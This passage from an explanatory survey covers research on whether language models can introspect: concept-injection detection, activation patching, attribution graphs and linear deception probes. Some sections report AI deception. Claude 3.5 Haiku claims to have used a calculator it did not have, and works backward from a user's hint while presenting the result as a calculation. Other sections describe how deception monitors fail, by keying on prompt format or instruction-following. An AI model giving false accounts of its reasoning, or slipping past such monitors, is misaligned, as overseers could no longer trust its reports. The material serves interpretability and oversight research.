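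A model doesn't acquire this ability just by learning to predict text. Before its later training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 42% of clean runs and about as often in runs with an injection. Macar and colleagues also tested versions of another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, saved at successive stages of training. Training OLMo to imitate good example answers didn't teach it to tell runs with an injection from clean ones. The ability first appeared when its developers trained it on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Neither model had been trained to detect injections.

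Later training can also suppress this ability. Macar and colleagues removed from Gemma a direction in the activations associated with refusing requests. At a moderate injection strength, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that learning to refuse also teaches a model to deny having thoughts or internal states. In another test, they trained a single list of numbers to add to the model's activations. Adding it raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in that training, without increasing false alarms.

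Lederman and Mahowald found a similar effect in trials where their models answered "no". They converted the activations at each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" against "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in runs without an injection, but they dropped in the late layers. An auditor who read the activations could therefore have seen evidence of the injection even though the model answered "no".

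Zou and colleagues set a task that doesn't depend on interpreting sentences. They showed a model ten labelled words and either injected a concept at one of them or did nothing. The model had to answer with the label of the affected word or with "none", and the researchers looked only at its first token. A model that guessed among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The table shows averages over six ways of labelling the words:

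| Model | Named the right position | Correctly answered "none" in clean runs | Lowest clean-run score with any labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% | 50% |

Each model's score for naming the position comes from 100 test concepts. The researchers drew these from the 300 concepts, out of a large vocabulary, that the model had located best in earlier trials, so the scores don't show how well a model would do with a typical concept. False-alarm rates can also be high. On average, Llama named a position in 37% of clean runs, and in 87% of those with digits in shuffled order.

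A specific answer from Llama is still much better evidence than a claim that something has changed. Llama named some position in about 75% of injected runs, only twice as often as in clean runs. But it named the right position in 44% of injected runs, about 12 times the rate at which it would name any particular position in clean runs, which was about 4% on average.

To find out which parts of a model produce these answers, Zou and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another. They patched attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer. In each model, they found a set of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, that influenced whether the model reported any change. Restoring the gate heads' outputs to their clean values, while leaving the injection in place, raised the rate of "none" answers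 from 38% to 82% in Qwen, from 25% to 61% in Llama and from 24% to 81% in Gemma. Putting these heads' outputs from injected runs into clean runs made the models report changes that weren't there.

One or two heads in a later layer, which the researchers call router heads, influenced which position the model named. In one test, the researchers gave the gate heads outputs from an injection at one word and the router heads outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' word in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 3% to 5%. When the gate heads had clean outputs, giving the router heads the location didn't fully restore the reports.

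These gate heads are different components from Macar and colleagues' gate features, which promote a denial. Zou and colleagues also point out that the earlier study used a separately trained approximation of the model and had another model judge free-form replies, whereas they patched the model's own heads and scored fixed answers. Both studies found that a model can contain information about an injection without reporting it.

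### A general shift towards "yes"

Injecting a concept might just make a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found exactly this in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the gap between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO", which are the logarithms of quantities proportional to the two probabilities:

gap = score(YES) − score(NO)

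P(YES), if the model must choose one of the two, = 1 / (1 + e^−gap)

Without an injection, the average gap was −3.96, or a probability of about 2% for "YES". A strong injection at the earliest layer raised the gap by 3.19, to −0.77, or about 32%. The researchers counted an increase in the gap as a detection, and by this measure the model was right 97.3% of the time. But the same injection raised the gap by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999, so the apparent detection was entirely due to a general shift toward "YES".

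Evidence from the larger models suggests that a general shift can't be the whole explanation. Lindsey gave Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers "no", and injection didn't make it say "yes" more often. In Gemma, Macar and colleagues tested whether detection depends on a single direction in the activations that promotes agreement. If it did, at most one of two opposite vectors could trigger detection. But for pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, both the difference between their vectors and its opposite triggered detection in 23.3% of cases.

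Lederman and Mahowald used controls closer to the real question, and their results are less reassuring. They asked Qwen whether another model had received an injected thought. At many layers, it answered "yes" as often as it did about itself. Even at one of the layers where the rates differed, a strong injection made it claim to feel as though it had hands in 29% of coherent trials, and agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. It claimed to detect an injection in itself more often than it accepted any of these absurd claims, so the effect doesn't disappear. But some of the detections at that layer may come from a readiness to accept strange claims about experiments.

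Questions that can't be answered with "yes" avoid this difficulty. Hahami and colleagues asked the same small Llama model which of ten sentences contained an injection, and it was right up to 88% of the time. When they injected two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It did this well only when the injection was in the first few layers, and from about the middle of the model onwards it did no better than chance. Since the same model had failed a proper test of detection, the wording of the question matters as much as the choice of model.

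### Whether this is only anomaly detection

A model that finds the disturbed sentence may only be responding to unusual activations. Singh and colleagues, who hold that introspection requires a second-order representation, argue that a simple anomaly detector could produce such results.

Zou and colleagues answer that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection, provided that the report depends on the internal change and isn't a direct translation of it. They also tested whether their models respond to any large enough disturbance. When they injected random directions of the same size as the concept vectors, the models named a position about as rarely as in clean runs, and found the right position in 0.8% (Qwen), 6.7% (Llama) and 0% (Gemma) of trials. Lindsey similarly found that Opus 4.1 detected random vectors in just 9 of 100 trials, and only at a higher strength.

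These results rule out a detector that responds to size alone. But Zou and colleagues compared the concepts that worked best with unselected random directions, so their comparison exaggerates the difference. A detector could also respond only to directions that the model normally uses, as Lindsey suggests, and would then ignore most random ones.

The gate heads don't settle the matter either. They show that the model does more than convert a disturbance directly into a position, because it can have the location and still answer "none", but a simple alarm with a separate switch would behave the same way. For a checker, the more pressing limitation is that such an alarm might miss a concealed goal the model acquired in training, because that goal would be part of its normal activations. A model that can report a foreign pattern in its activations may still be useful for detecting tampering.

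### States that arise naturally

Models never encounter injected concepts in training or ordinary use, and Lindsey acknowledges that his results may not apply under natural conditions. To study natural states in the same way, researchers need ones whose true values are already known.

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) asked models about their own processing. Proprioception is the sense of where one's limbs are, and he chose the word to kehis question separate from introspection. Many recent models contain sets of small networks called experts, and at each layer a component called a router sends each token to a few of them. Geiping asked, for example, which expert the router at layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". This ranking happens in normal operation and doesn't appear in the text, but anyone with access to the activations can look it up.

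Language models can't answer questions about their own routing without special training, because nothing in their usual training shows it to them. Geiping therefore trained several small models to answer them. Training also changes the routing, so he took each correct answer from the same run of the model that he was training on. An outdated answer would have taught the model to guess from context instead.

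A model could still do fairly well by learning which expert usually handles "cat". As a baseline, he used a table that always gives the most frequent answer for the same word and layer. These are the results for his main model, LFM2.5, across different versions of the training:

| Question about a particular word | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Which expert ranked highest? | 19.0% | 62–72% |
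| What was the likeliest next word, apart from the one that followed? | 14.1% | 55–68% |
| What share of the weight did the top expert get? | 5.6% | 5–8% |
| What probability did a given layer imply for the next word? | 76.5% | 77–78% |

With 32 experts in each layer, a random guess would identify the top one 3.1% of the time. The model clearly learned more about its routing than the table contains, but it hardly learned to report the top expert's share. It scored highest on the last question but barely improved on the table there, so that score is not evidence that it can access its own states.

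The study shows that a model can learn to report some natural states accurately, but not that the untrained ability Lindsey found in Claude extends to them. Facts about routing are also far simpler than a goal or a suspicion.

It is also unclear what the trained model's answers depend on. When two experts are almost tied, rounding errors can change which one comes first, depending on whether the computer processes the same prompt alone or with others. Geiping's model still named one of the two experts in these cases, but it was no better than chance at identifying which one came first. When he overrode the router's choices, the model's reports were usually more accurate than chance, but not when he replaced the top expert with a random one. The model may therefore be working out its answer from the same information the router uses, which would usually give the right expert even if the router's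 choice didn't cause the report.

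## Tracing whether a report and the behaviour it describes share a cause

Geiping's model is one of several whose accurate reports may not depend on the states they describe. To test whether a report is grounded, a checker can find the components that drive the behaviour and those that drive the report, and see whether they are the same. If the preference that makes a model choose large condos also makes it say that it likes large condos, the report is grounded.

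A component that a model uses both to make choices and to describe a preference is evidence of a shared cause only if it carries the preference itself. For example, a model has to read the name "Macbeth" both to choose as Macbeth and to describe Macbeth's tastes. Disturbing the components that read the name would disrupt both answers, even if the model stored the habit of choosing and the description separately.

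Grounding requires only that changing a model's behaviour changes its self-description. Li would also like causation to run the other way, so that training a model to describe itself differently changes its behaviour.

### Activation patching

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this copying of activations from one run into another with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The procedure is:

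1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat this for the other components.

The choice of prompts determines which components patching can reveal. Here only the landmark differs between the prompts, so patching reveals components that process the landmark or retrieve its location. It doesn't reveal components that detect that the sentence is in English, because those do the same thing in both runs.

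*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses a standard scale for the result:

recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

The clean run shows the behaviour under study, and the corrupted run uses the altered prompt. Each score is the one the model gives to the clean run's answer. Suppose "Rome" scores 8 after the Colosseum prompt and 2 after the Louvre prompt. If copying one component's activations from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run raises the score to 5, the recovery is (5 − 2) / (8 − 2) = 0.5, or half the difference between the two runs.

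Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary for it. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a model holds two copies of a preference and can base its report on either one. Corrupting one copy doesn't change the report, so a checker might wrongly conclude that the report doesn't depend on the preference. Restoring one copy in a corrupted run would reveal the dependence. If the report instead depends on two components at once, restoring only one has no effect, but corrupting either one breaks the report.

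Real models do have spare components. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which researchers disabled one component and others made up for about 70% of the lost effect. They also describe path patching, which limits a patch's direct effect to one chosen later component. A checker could use it to test whether the component that holds a preference feeds directly into the one that produces the report.

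### A cheaper estimate

Activation patching needs a separate run for each patch. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* (2023) estimates the effects of all the patches from just three calculations: a clean run, a corrupted run, and a backward pass, which works out how steeply the output score would rise or fall with each activation. For a single activation, the estimate is:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × slope

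If the activation is 3 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run, and the slope is 0.5, the estimated effect is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. For a component with many activations, the researcher adds up these products. Nanda calculates that, for a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, this method is about 30,000 times faster than patching every attention head at every position.

The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. If the output stays flat until the activation passes 2 and then rises sharply, the slope at 1 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, however large the real effect may be. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two ways the method can miss important components. Nanda found the estimates decent for small components, such as the output of one attention head, and poor for the whole residual stream. He recommends using them to find candidates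 and then checking those with real patches.

### Attribution graphs

Patching shows which components affect a model's output but not what they represent. An attribution graph is meant to show both for one prompt and one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one.

They first train a substitute for the model's multi-layer perceptrons. It consists of features, most of which are inactive at any moment. Many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or words that rhyme. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. On its own, the substitute is a rough copy. For a smaller model, the best substitute predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts.

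For each prompt, the researchers therefore add correction terms that make up the difference between the copy and the original. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine the positions each token draws on, to those from the original model's run. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though possibly by a different process.

With these parts fixed, one feature's direct influence on another is a simple product:

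influence = activation of the first feature × strength of the connection

If a feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a second feature has a strength of 3, the first feature adds 6 to the second's input. A program calculates these influences, which can number in the millions, and removes the least important ones. With the default settings, this cuts the number of features and other nodes about tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones together.

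The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and other graphs might explain the same output. To test a graph, researchers change the features in the original model and see whether the output changes as predicted. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas as an intermediate step towards the answer "Austin". When they suppressed these features and activated features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This wouldn't have happened if the model had only memorised "Dallas" and "Austin" together.

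Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that makes such graphs for popular open models, so researchers outside the company can build and test them.

### Three pieces of written reasoning

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare what Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote while solving three problems with how it produced the key number:

| Problem | What the model wrote | What the graph showed |
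|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | It took the square root of 64 | It did take the square root of 64 |
| Cosine of 23,423 | It used a calculator | No sign of a calculation |
| Cosine of 23,423, then multiply by 5, with a hint that the final answer is 4 | It calculated the cosine as 0.8 | It divided 4 by 5 |

In the first case, the written step matches the step that produced the answer. The addition example lacked this kind of evidence for the carried 1.

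The second description must be false, because the model had no calculator. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense: making something up without regard for whether it is true. The number itself may not have been a pure guess, since the cosines of random numbers are most often close to 1 or −1, and the model could have used this fact in a way that the graph didn't show.

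In the third case, some of the features for 5 came from the model's own preceding statement that it would multiply by 5. When the researchers suppressed any group of features on the path to 0.8, the groups that depended on it became less active, as the graph predicted.

If the angle is in radians, its cosine is about 0.76, so the answer of 0.8 was nearly right, although the model had worked it out from the user's hint. A checker who tested only the number might have taken its closeness as a sign that the model had done the calculation.

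The graph shows how the model used the hint but not why it drew on the hint at all, because the method treats attention patterns as fixed and doesn't explain them. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a way to add explanations of attention to the graphs. Lindsey and colleagues also knew roughly what they were looking for, and an auditor who didn't would have a harder task. Each graph also explains only one token of what may be a long report.

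### Comparing the causes of an answer and its explanation

Researchers can compare the causes of a report with the causes of the behaviour it describes without understanding either set. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) tested this on six versions of Google's Gemma 2. The researchers had each model answer a question and then explain its answer. Using activation patching, they measured how much the activations at each word and layer contributed to the answer and to the explanation. They then compared the two resulting grids of numbers using a score that is 1 if the pattern of causes is the same.

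On common-sense questions, the models trained to follow instructions scored 0.25, 0.39 and 0.37, in order of size. Before that training, the same models scored 0.13, 0.18 and 0.34. Yeo and colleagues conclude that the training tends to make explanations more faithful, but they included three worked examples in the prompt only for the models without it, which could have affected the scores.

It's also unclear how well these scores measure grounding. Each model explained its answer after giving it, and both the answer and the explanation depended on the question's wording. A model could use the same important words to find an answer and then to invent a plausible reason for it. The researchers had no separate record of the models' real reasons, so they couldn't check whether higher scores went with truer explanations.

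### Where a model stores its preferences

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, David Atkinson, Dillon Plunkett and David Bau made this kind of comparison on models whose reports they could check for accuracy. They used the preference task, in which a model learns to make choices for imaginary characters with random tastes. They trained an adapter (a set of small matrices added to a model's fixed weights) on choices for 100 characters.

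Two versions of the adapter for Qwen3-32B were compared, one saved before its reports became accurate and one saved after. Both versions chose well, but the correlation between reports and choices was only 0.25 for the earlier version, compared with 0.83 for the later one.

To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from more and more layers and checked when the preferences disappeared. In the later version, the preferences were stored five or six layers earlier. They suggest that the model already has mechanisms for putting information into words, and that these can use a preference only if it appears early enough, because a layer can't use what a later layer computes.

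They tested this idea on the 40-layer Qwen3-14B, which had learned to choose well but not to report accurately. Training an adapter on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate, whereas training only later layers gave a correlation between reports and choices that was around zero or negative. The improvement therefore depended on which layers they trained, not just how many.

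An accurate adapter for Google's Gemma 4 31B also stored its preferences in early layers. Qwen's reports had become accurate long after its choices did, but Gemma's reports didn't have that long delay. The researchers don't know why Qwen's preferences moved to earlier layers.

The way of asking also mattered. When Qwen3-32B wrote out its reasoning before reporting, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. This was a single run, but it suggests that a model that can't state a preference immediately may still be able to work it out, perhaps by imagining some choices.

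### Recognising accurate reporters without reading their reports

Atkinson and colleagues then tested whether they could tell accurate reporters from inaccurate ones by their internal processes alone. For each new character, they trained two small adapters on the same choices, one on top of the early version of Qwen3-32B and one on top of the later version. The large adapters underneath stayed fixed and already contained much of what the task requires, such as the ability to recognise which task the prompt sets, so the small adapters mostly had to store the new character's preferences.

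The researchers kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the later version reported accurately. They required the correlation between reports and choices to be above 0.9 for that model and below 0.3 for the other.

For each model, they gradually turned the small adapter up from off to fully on and used attribution patching to estimate how much each part of it contributed. They did this once for choosing, where the relevant output is "A" or "B", and once for reporting, where it is the digits of the stated weights. Each model therefore had two long lists of numbers, and the researchers compared them using cosine similarity:

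similarity = (sum of the products of matching entries) / (length of list 1 × length of list 2)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose an adapter has only three parts. Their contributions to choosing are (3, 4, 0), and their contributions to reporting are (4, 3, 0). The products add up to 12 + 12 + 0 = 24, and each list has a length of 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. If the contributions to reporting were (3, 0, 4), only the first part would contribute to both tasks, and the similarity would be 9/25 = 0.36.

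The accurate reporters had an average similarity of 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). So even the accurate reporters used partly different components for the two tasks, much as in the second made-up example.

In the models that reported accurately, contributions to both choosing and reporting peaked at layer 38. In the models that reported inaccurately, contributions to reporting also peaked at layer 38, but contributions to choosing peaked at layer 49. This fits the idea that their preferences formed too late to influence the report.

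The result depends on measuring slopes at several points. The researchers used seven as they increased the adapter's strength. With only one point, the difference in similarity was 0.06, and its confidence interval included zero. With four or more, it was between 0.26 and 0.31. Selecting clear-cut pairs matters less, since the difference was still 0.21 for ten pairs chosen at random, without the accuracy requirements.

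Since attribution scores are only estimates, the researchers also intervened directly. They ranked the matrices in a small adapter by their importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones, and tested the model on the other task. They measured how much of the full adapter's effect returned:

share recovered = 1 − (distance with some matrices on / distance with none on)

Distance here is how far the model's token probabilities are from those with the full adapter. If the distance is 2.0 with no matrices on and 0.5 with ten on, those ten recover 75% of the effect. The inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many matrices as the accurate ones to recover the same share. So the matrices that mattered for choosing contributed much more to reporting in the accurate reporters than in the inaccurate ones, and the same was true of the contribution to choosing from matrices that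 mattered for reporting.

Randomly chosen matrices also recovered more of the effect in the accurate reporters. Atkinson and colleagues take this as a further sign that the two tasks share weights. It could also mean that these adapters spread their effects over more matrices, so that any selection would recover more of the effect.

### What the similarity score says about one model

The two groups' scores overlap, and those of the accurate reporters vary more widely, with a standard deviation of 0.26 against 0.10 for the inaccurate reporters. Atkinson and colleagues therefore say that their method tells groups apart, not individual models. They regard a high score as good evidence that a model reports accurately, but a low score as only weak evidence that it doesn't.

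A rough calculation shows why. It assumes that the scores in each group follow a bell curve, which may not be true, and that a model is equally likely to belong to either group. A score of 0.34 would then raise the probability that the model reports accurately from 50% to about 92%. But no score, however low, would reduce that probability below about 18%, because many accurate reporters also have low scores.

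All the accurate reporters were built on the later version of the model and all the inaccurate ones on the early version. The later version had trained for three times as long, so the scores could also partly reflect some other effect of the extra training. To avoid this problem, the researchers compared 100 characters within the early version alone, since it described some characters' preferences better than others. Similarity and accuracy were positively correlated, as expected, but the correlation was only 0.197, with a confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.375. Similarity would therefore explain only about 4% of the variation in accuracy.

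The researchers also tested the method under very favourable conditions, using preferences that were simple weighted sums of five attributes and studying adapters rather than whole models. Singh and colleagues note that the preference task concerns stable traits, not the computation behind a particular answer. A high score would therefore be stronger evidence for "I generally prefer quiet hotels" than for "I chose this hotel because it was quiet". Nobody knows whether the method would work for reports that can't be checked another way, which is where it would be most useful.

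However, the method doesn't require anyone to understand the report. Atkinson and colleagues point out that it would still apply if a model stated its preferences in code or in a language the checker couldn't read.

They also suggest that some accurate reporters with low scores may be "correct confabulators", models that describe their preferences correctly but through a mechanism that doesn't depend on those preferences. If so, the low score would correctly show that the report is ungrounded. But a low score could also come from errors in the estimates, or from a single preference that affects choices and reports through different parts of the adapter. To tell these apart, a checker would have to alter the preference inside the model and see whether the report changes with it.

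## Reading states from activations with probes and text decoders

A checker can compare the causes of a report with the causes of the behaviour it describes, but a report such as "I don't suspect a test" may not describe any obvious behaviour. The checker can instead try to read the state from the model's activations and see whether it matches the report. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which detects one property that the researcher chose in advance. Newer tools describe activations in words.

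### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to detect deception. They collect responses that they can label as deceptive or honest and record the activations at one layer for each response. They then look for a direction, which is a list of weights, that separates the two groups. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes two common ways to find it. The simpler one subtracts one group's average from the other's:

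w = average of deceptive activations − average of honest activations

To score a new response, the researcher multiplies each of its activations, h, by the matching weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

Suppose a model has only three activations. If the deceptive average is (5, 1, 3) and the honest average is (2, 1, 4), the direction is their difference, (3, 0, −1). The deceptive average scores 12 and the honest one scores 2, so the researcher might set the threshold halfway between them, at 7. A new response with activations (4, 2, 2) scores 12 − 2 = 10, so the probe flags it as deceptive.

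The other common method is logistic regression, which Plunkett and colleagues used to estimate the weights behind a model's choices. Here it finds the weights that best predict the labels. With either method, a lower threshold flags more deceptive responses but also more honest ones. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the probe scores a randomly picked deceptive response higher than a randomly picked honest one. A probe that scores responses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that always scores the honest response higher has an AUROC of 0.

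### Whether the probe reads the property or learns the task

A probe may do well because it has learned the task from its training examples, not because the activations contain the property. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself.

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives an example with parts of speech. A probe might label "walk" as a verb only because it has memorised that word. For the control task, the researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective. They relabel the texts accordingly and train a new probe on them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

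selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 60% on the control task has a selectivity of 35 percentage points. If it scored 93% on the control task instead, its 95% on the real task would be poor evidence that the activations encode parts of speech.

However, low selectivity doesn't prove that the probe learned the task itself instead of reading the information from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech, so it looked unselective, although the researchers' other tests had suggested the opposite. They concluded that it was wrong to assume activations can't contain the information needed for a random task. Activations usually show which word the model is processing, and the word determines its random label.

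A control is more useful if it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when patched into another run. Patches from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting only position. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the controls' by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the real probes had detected more than position.

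*Rift* (2026) shows why such controls matter for deception. A probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated its lies from its honest answers about science and history. But every lie came from a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt. Success on new topics doesn't rule this out if the prompts still differ in the same way.

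### Deception probes on new kinds of lie

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained several deception probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). For one probe, they gave a model each true scientific statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The probe learned to distinguish the two cases using the model's activations at the words of the statement. For another probe, they used short stories in which a character has a reason either to lie or to tell the truth.

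In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues rebuilt these probes and six others and tested them on 8,916 responses from three open models. Each model answered questions truthfully as an ordinary assistant and falsely in the role of someone such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the probes separated the true answers from the false ones fairly well. But the two kinds of answer followed different instructions, so a probe could succeed by detecting the role.

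The researchers then removed this clue by placing both answers after the instruction to play the role. In a further test, they set true answers against obedience. The model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, as more truthful than "[11]". The table shows the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for both of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes, for a probe by Cundy and Gleave that learned from truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompts, and for a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues:

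| Probe | Different instructions | Same role | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, honesty instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, stories | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Cundy and Gleave | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Cundy and Gleave's probe did well in the role-play tests, but in the last test it almost always ranked a false answer that followed instructions as more truthful than a true answer that went against them. The probe seems to have partly learned to detect whether the model is following instructions, which normally goes together with honesty.

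The new probe's training included questions where the instructions demanded the wrong answer, so its perfect score in the last test was expected. Its score of 0.98 in the role-play test is better evidence because its training contained no such roles. Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, one probe reads the activations at the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?" It scored nearly perfectly when truth conflicted with obedience, and in two similar tests, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the same role.

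These results depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count any answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is openly playing a part. Someone who thinks an actor isn't lying wouldn't call every low score in the role-play test a failure, but that objection doesn't apply to the sums in brackets.

How well the probes work may also depend on the model. *Did you lie?* (2026), by Cooney, Africa and Irving, cites earlier work in which probes like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper also warns that models trained to lie for such tests may not believe the truths they are supposed to be hiding.

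Lie detectors have a further limitation with self-reports, because even a perfect one wouldn't flag a confabulation that the model doesn't represent as false. When Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it had carried the 1, for example, it may have had no belief to the contrary.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive responses and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. Suppose also that one response in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 responses, we would expect:

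| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 100 | 99,900 |
| Responses the probe flags | 95 | 999 |

The probe flags 1,094 responses, of which 95 are deceptive, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct. Most alarms are false because there are 999 times as many honest responses as deceptive ones, even though the probe is 95 times as likely to flag a given deceptive response as a given honest one.

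The same probe's alarms would be much more reliable in an audit designed to elicit deception. If one response in ten were deceptive, about 91% of the alarms would be correct. A developer who assumed that this figure also applied to ordinary use would greatly overestimate the share of alarms that are correct there.

Alarms can be useful even if most of them are false. People would have to read 1,094 responses instead of 100,000, and only about one in 20,000 of the unflagged responses would be deceptive. But a single alarm doesn't prove that a model lied. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct. A researcher would need more than 3,000 independent honest responses without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low.

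### Checking a model's ratings of its mood

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi used probes to check models' self-reports. They asked eight open models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, to rate how happy, interested, focused and impulsive they were from 0 to 9, and compared the ratings with the output of a probe for each state. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user.

To build the happiness probe, the researchers instructed a model to be happy or sad, had it answer neutral questions and compared its average activations in the two conditions. They then validated the probes without using any ratings. When they pushed a model's activations in opposite directions along a probe, a judge model identified which reply sounded happier, more interested, more focused or more impulsive with a median accuracy of 82%. Models also scored higher on a probe when told to express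 the corresponding state, even after the researchers removed the instruction from the text.

At every turn, the researchers asked for a rating and then deleted the question and answer, so that earlier ratings couldn't influence later ones. They didn't rely on a single random draw. They averaged the ten possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each:

rating = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9)

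The ratings hardly followed the probe scores. Over the ten turns, the average ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose, while the probe scores for all three fell. At any given turn, the rating had a clear positive relationship with the probe's score for the model's previous reply in only 13 of the 32 combinations of model and state. In those 13, the probe score explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in the ratings.

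When the researchers read the probes just before the model answered the question, they found a clear positive relationship in 19 combinations, in which the probe explained 13.6% of the variation. The question had changed the activations, moving the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same position after the user's real next message. A question about the length of the last reply moved them just as much, so the change isn't specific to questions about feelings.

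The ratings seem to have some grounding in the activations. Pushing the activations from one end of a probe's direction towards the other changed the average rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the state. But the ratings don't reliably reflect the state the model was asked about. In only 9 of the 32 combinations was a rating more closely related to the probe for the same state than to any of the other three. In Llama 3.1 8B, the happiness rating followed the interest probe far more closely than the happiness probe. The models' ratings of themselves also resembled their ratings of the user. Larger models' ratings did not track the state before the question any better.

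A mismatch may come from an error in the probe rather than in the rating. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that their probes may detect the emotion a text expresses rather than a separate state of the model. Probe readings taken after the question may also partly reflect the number the model is about to give. But the ratings didn't accurately describe even the mood of the model's last reply, so they are weak evidence of any deeper state. The researchers used only one wording and didn't let the models reason before answering, which might have helped.

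### Which states a model can put into words

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features without labels and rebuilds each set of activations from just a few of them, for example 4 times a feature for Texas plus 2 times a feature for capital cities. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most. Attribution graphs use similar features.

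A model may be unable to report some of what these tools find. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for representations that models can put into words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in the activations at a given layer affects the chance of the model producing that token, either immediately or later, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. The resulting direction for each token reflects a general readiness to produce it, rather than its role in one prompt.

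The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, a table of slopes. It turns activations into a ranked list of words. Only about 25 of the directions are strongly active at any moment. The researchers use the term J-space for the part of the activations that a small set of these directions can express.

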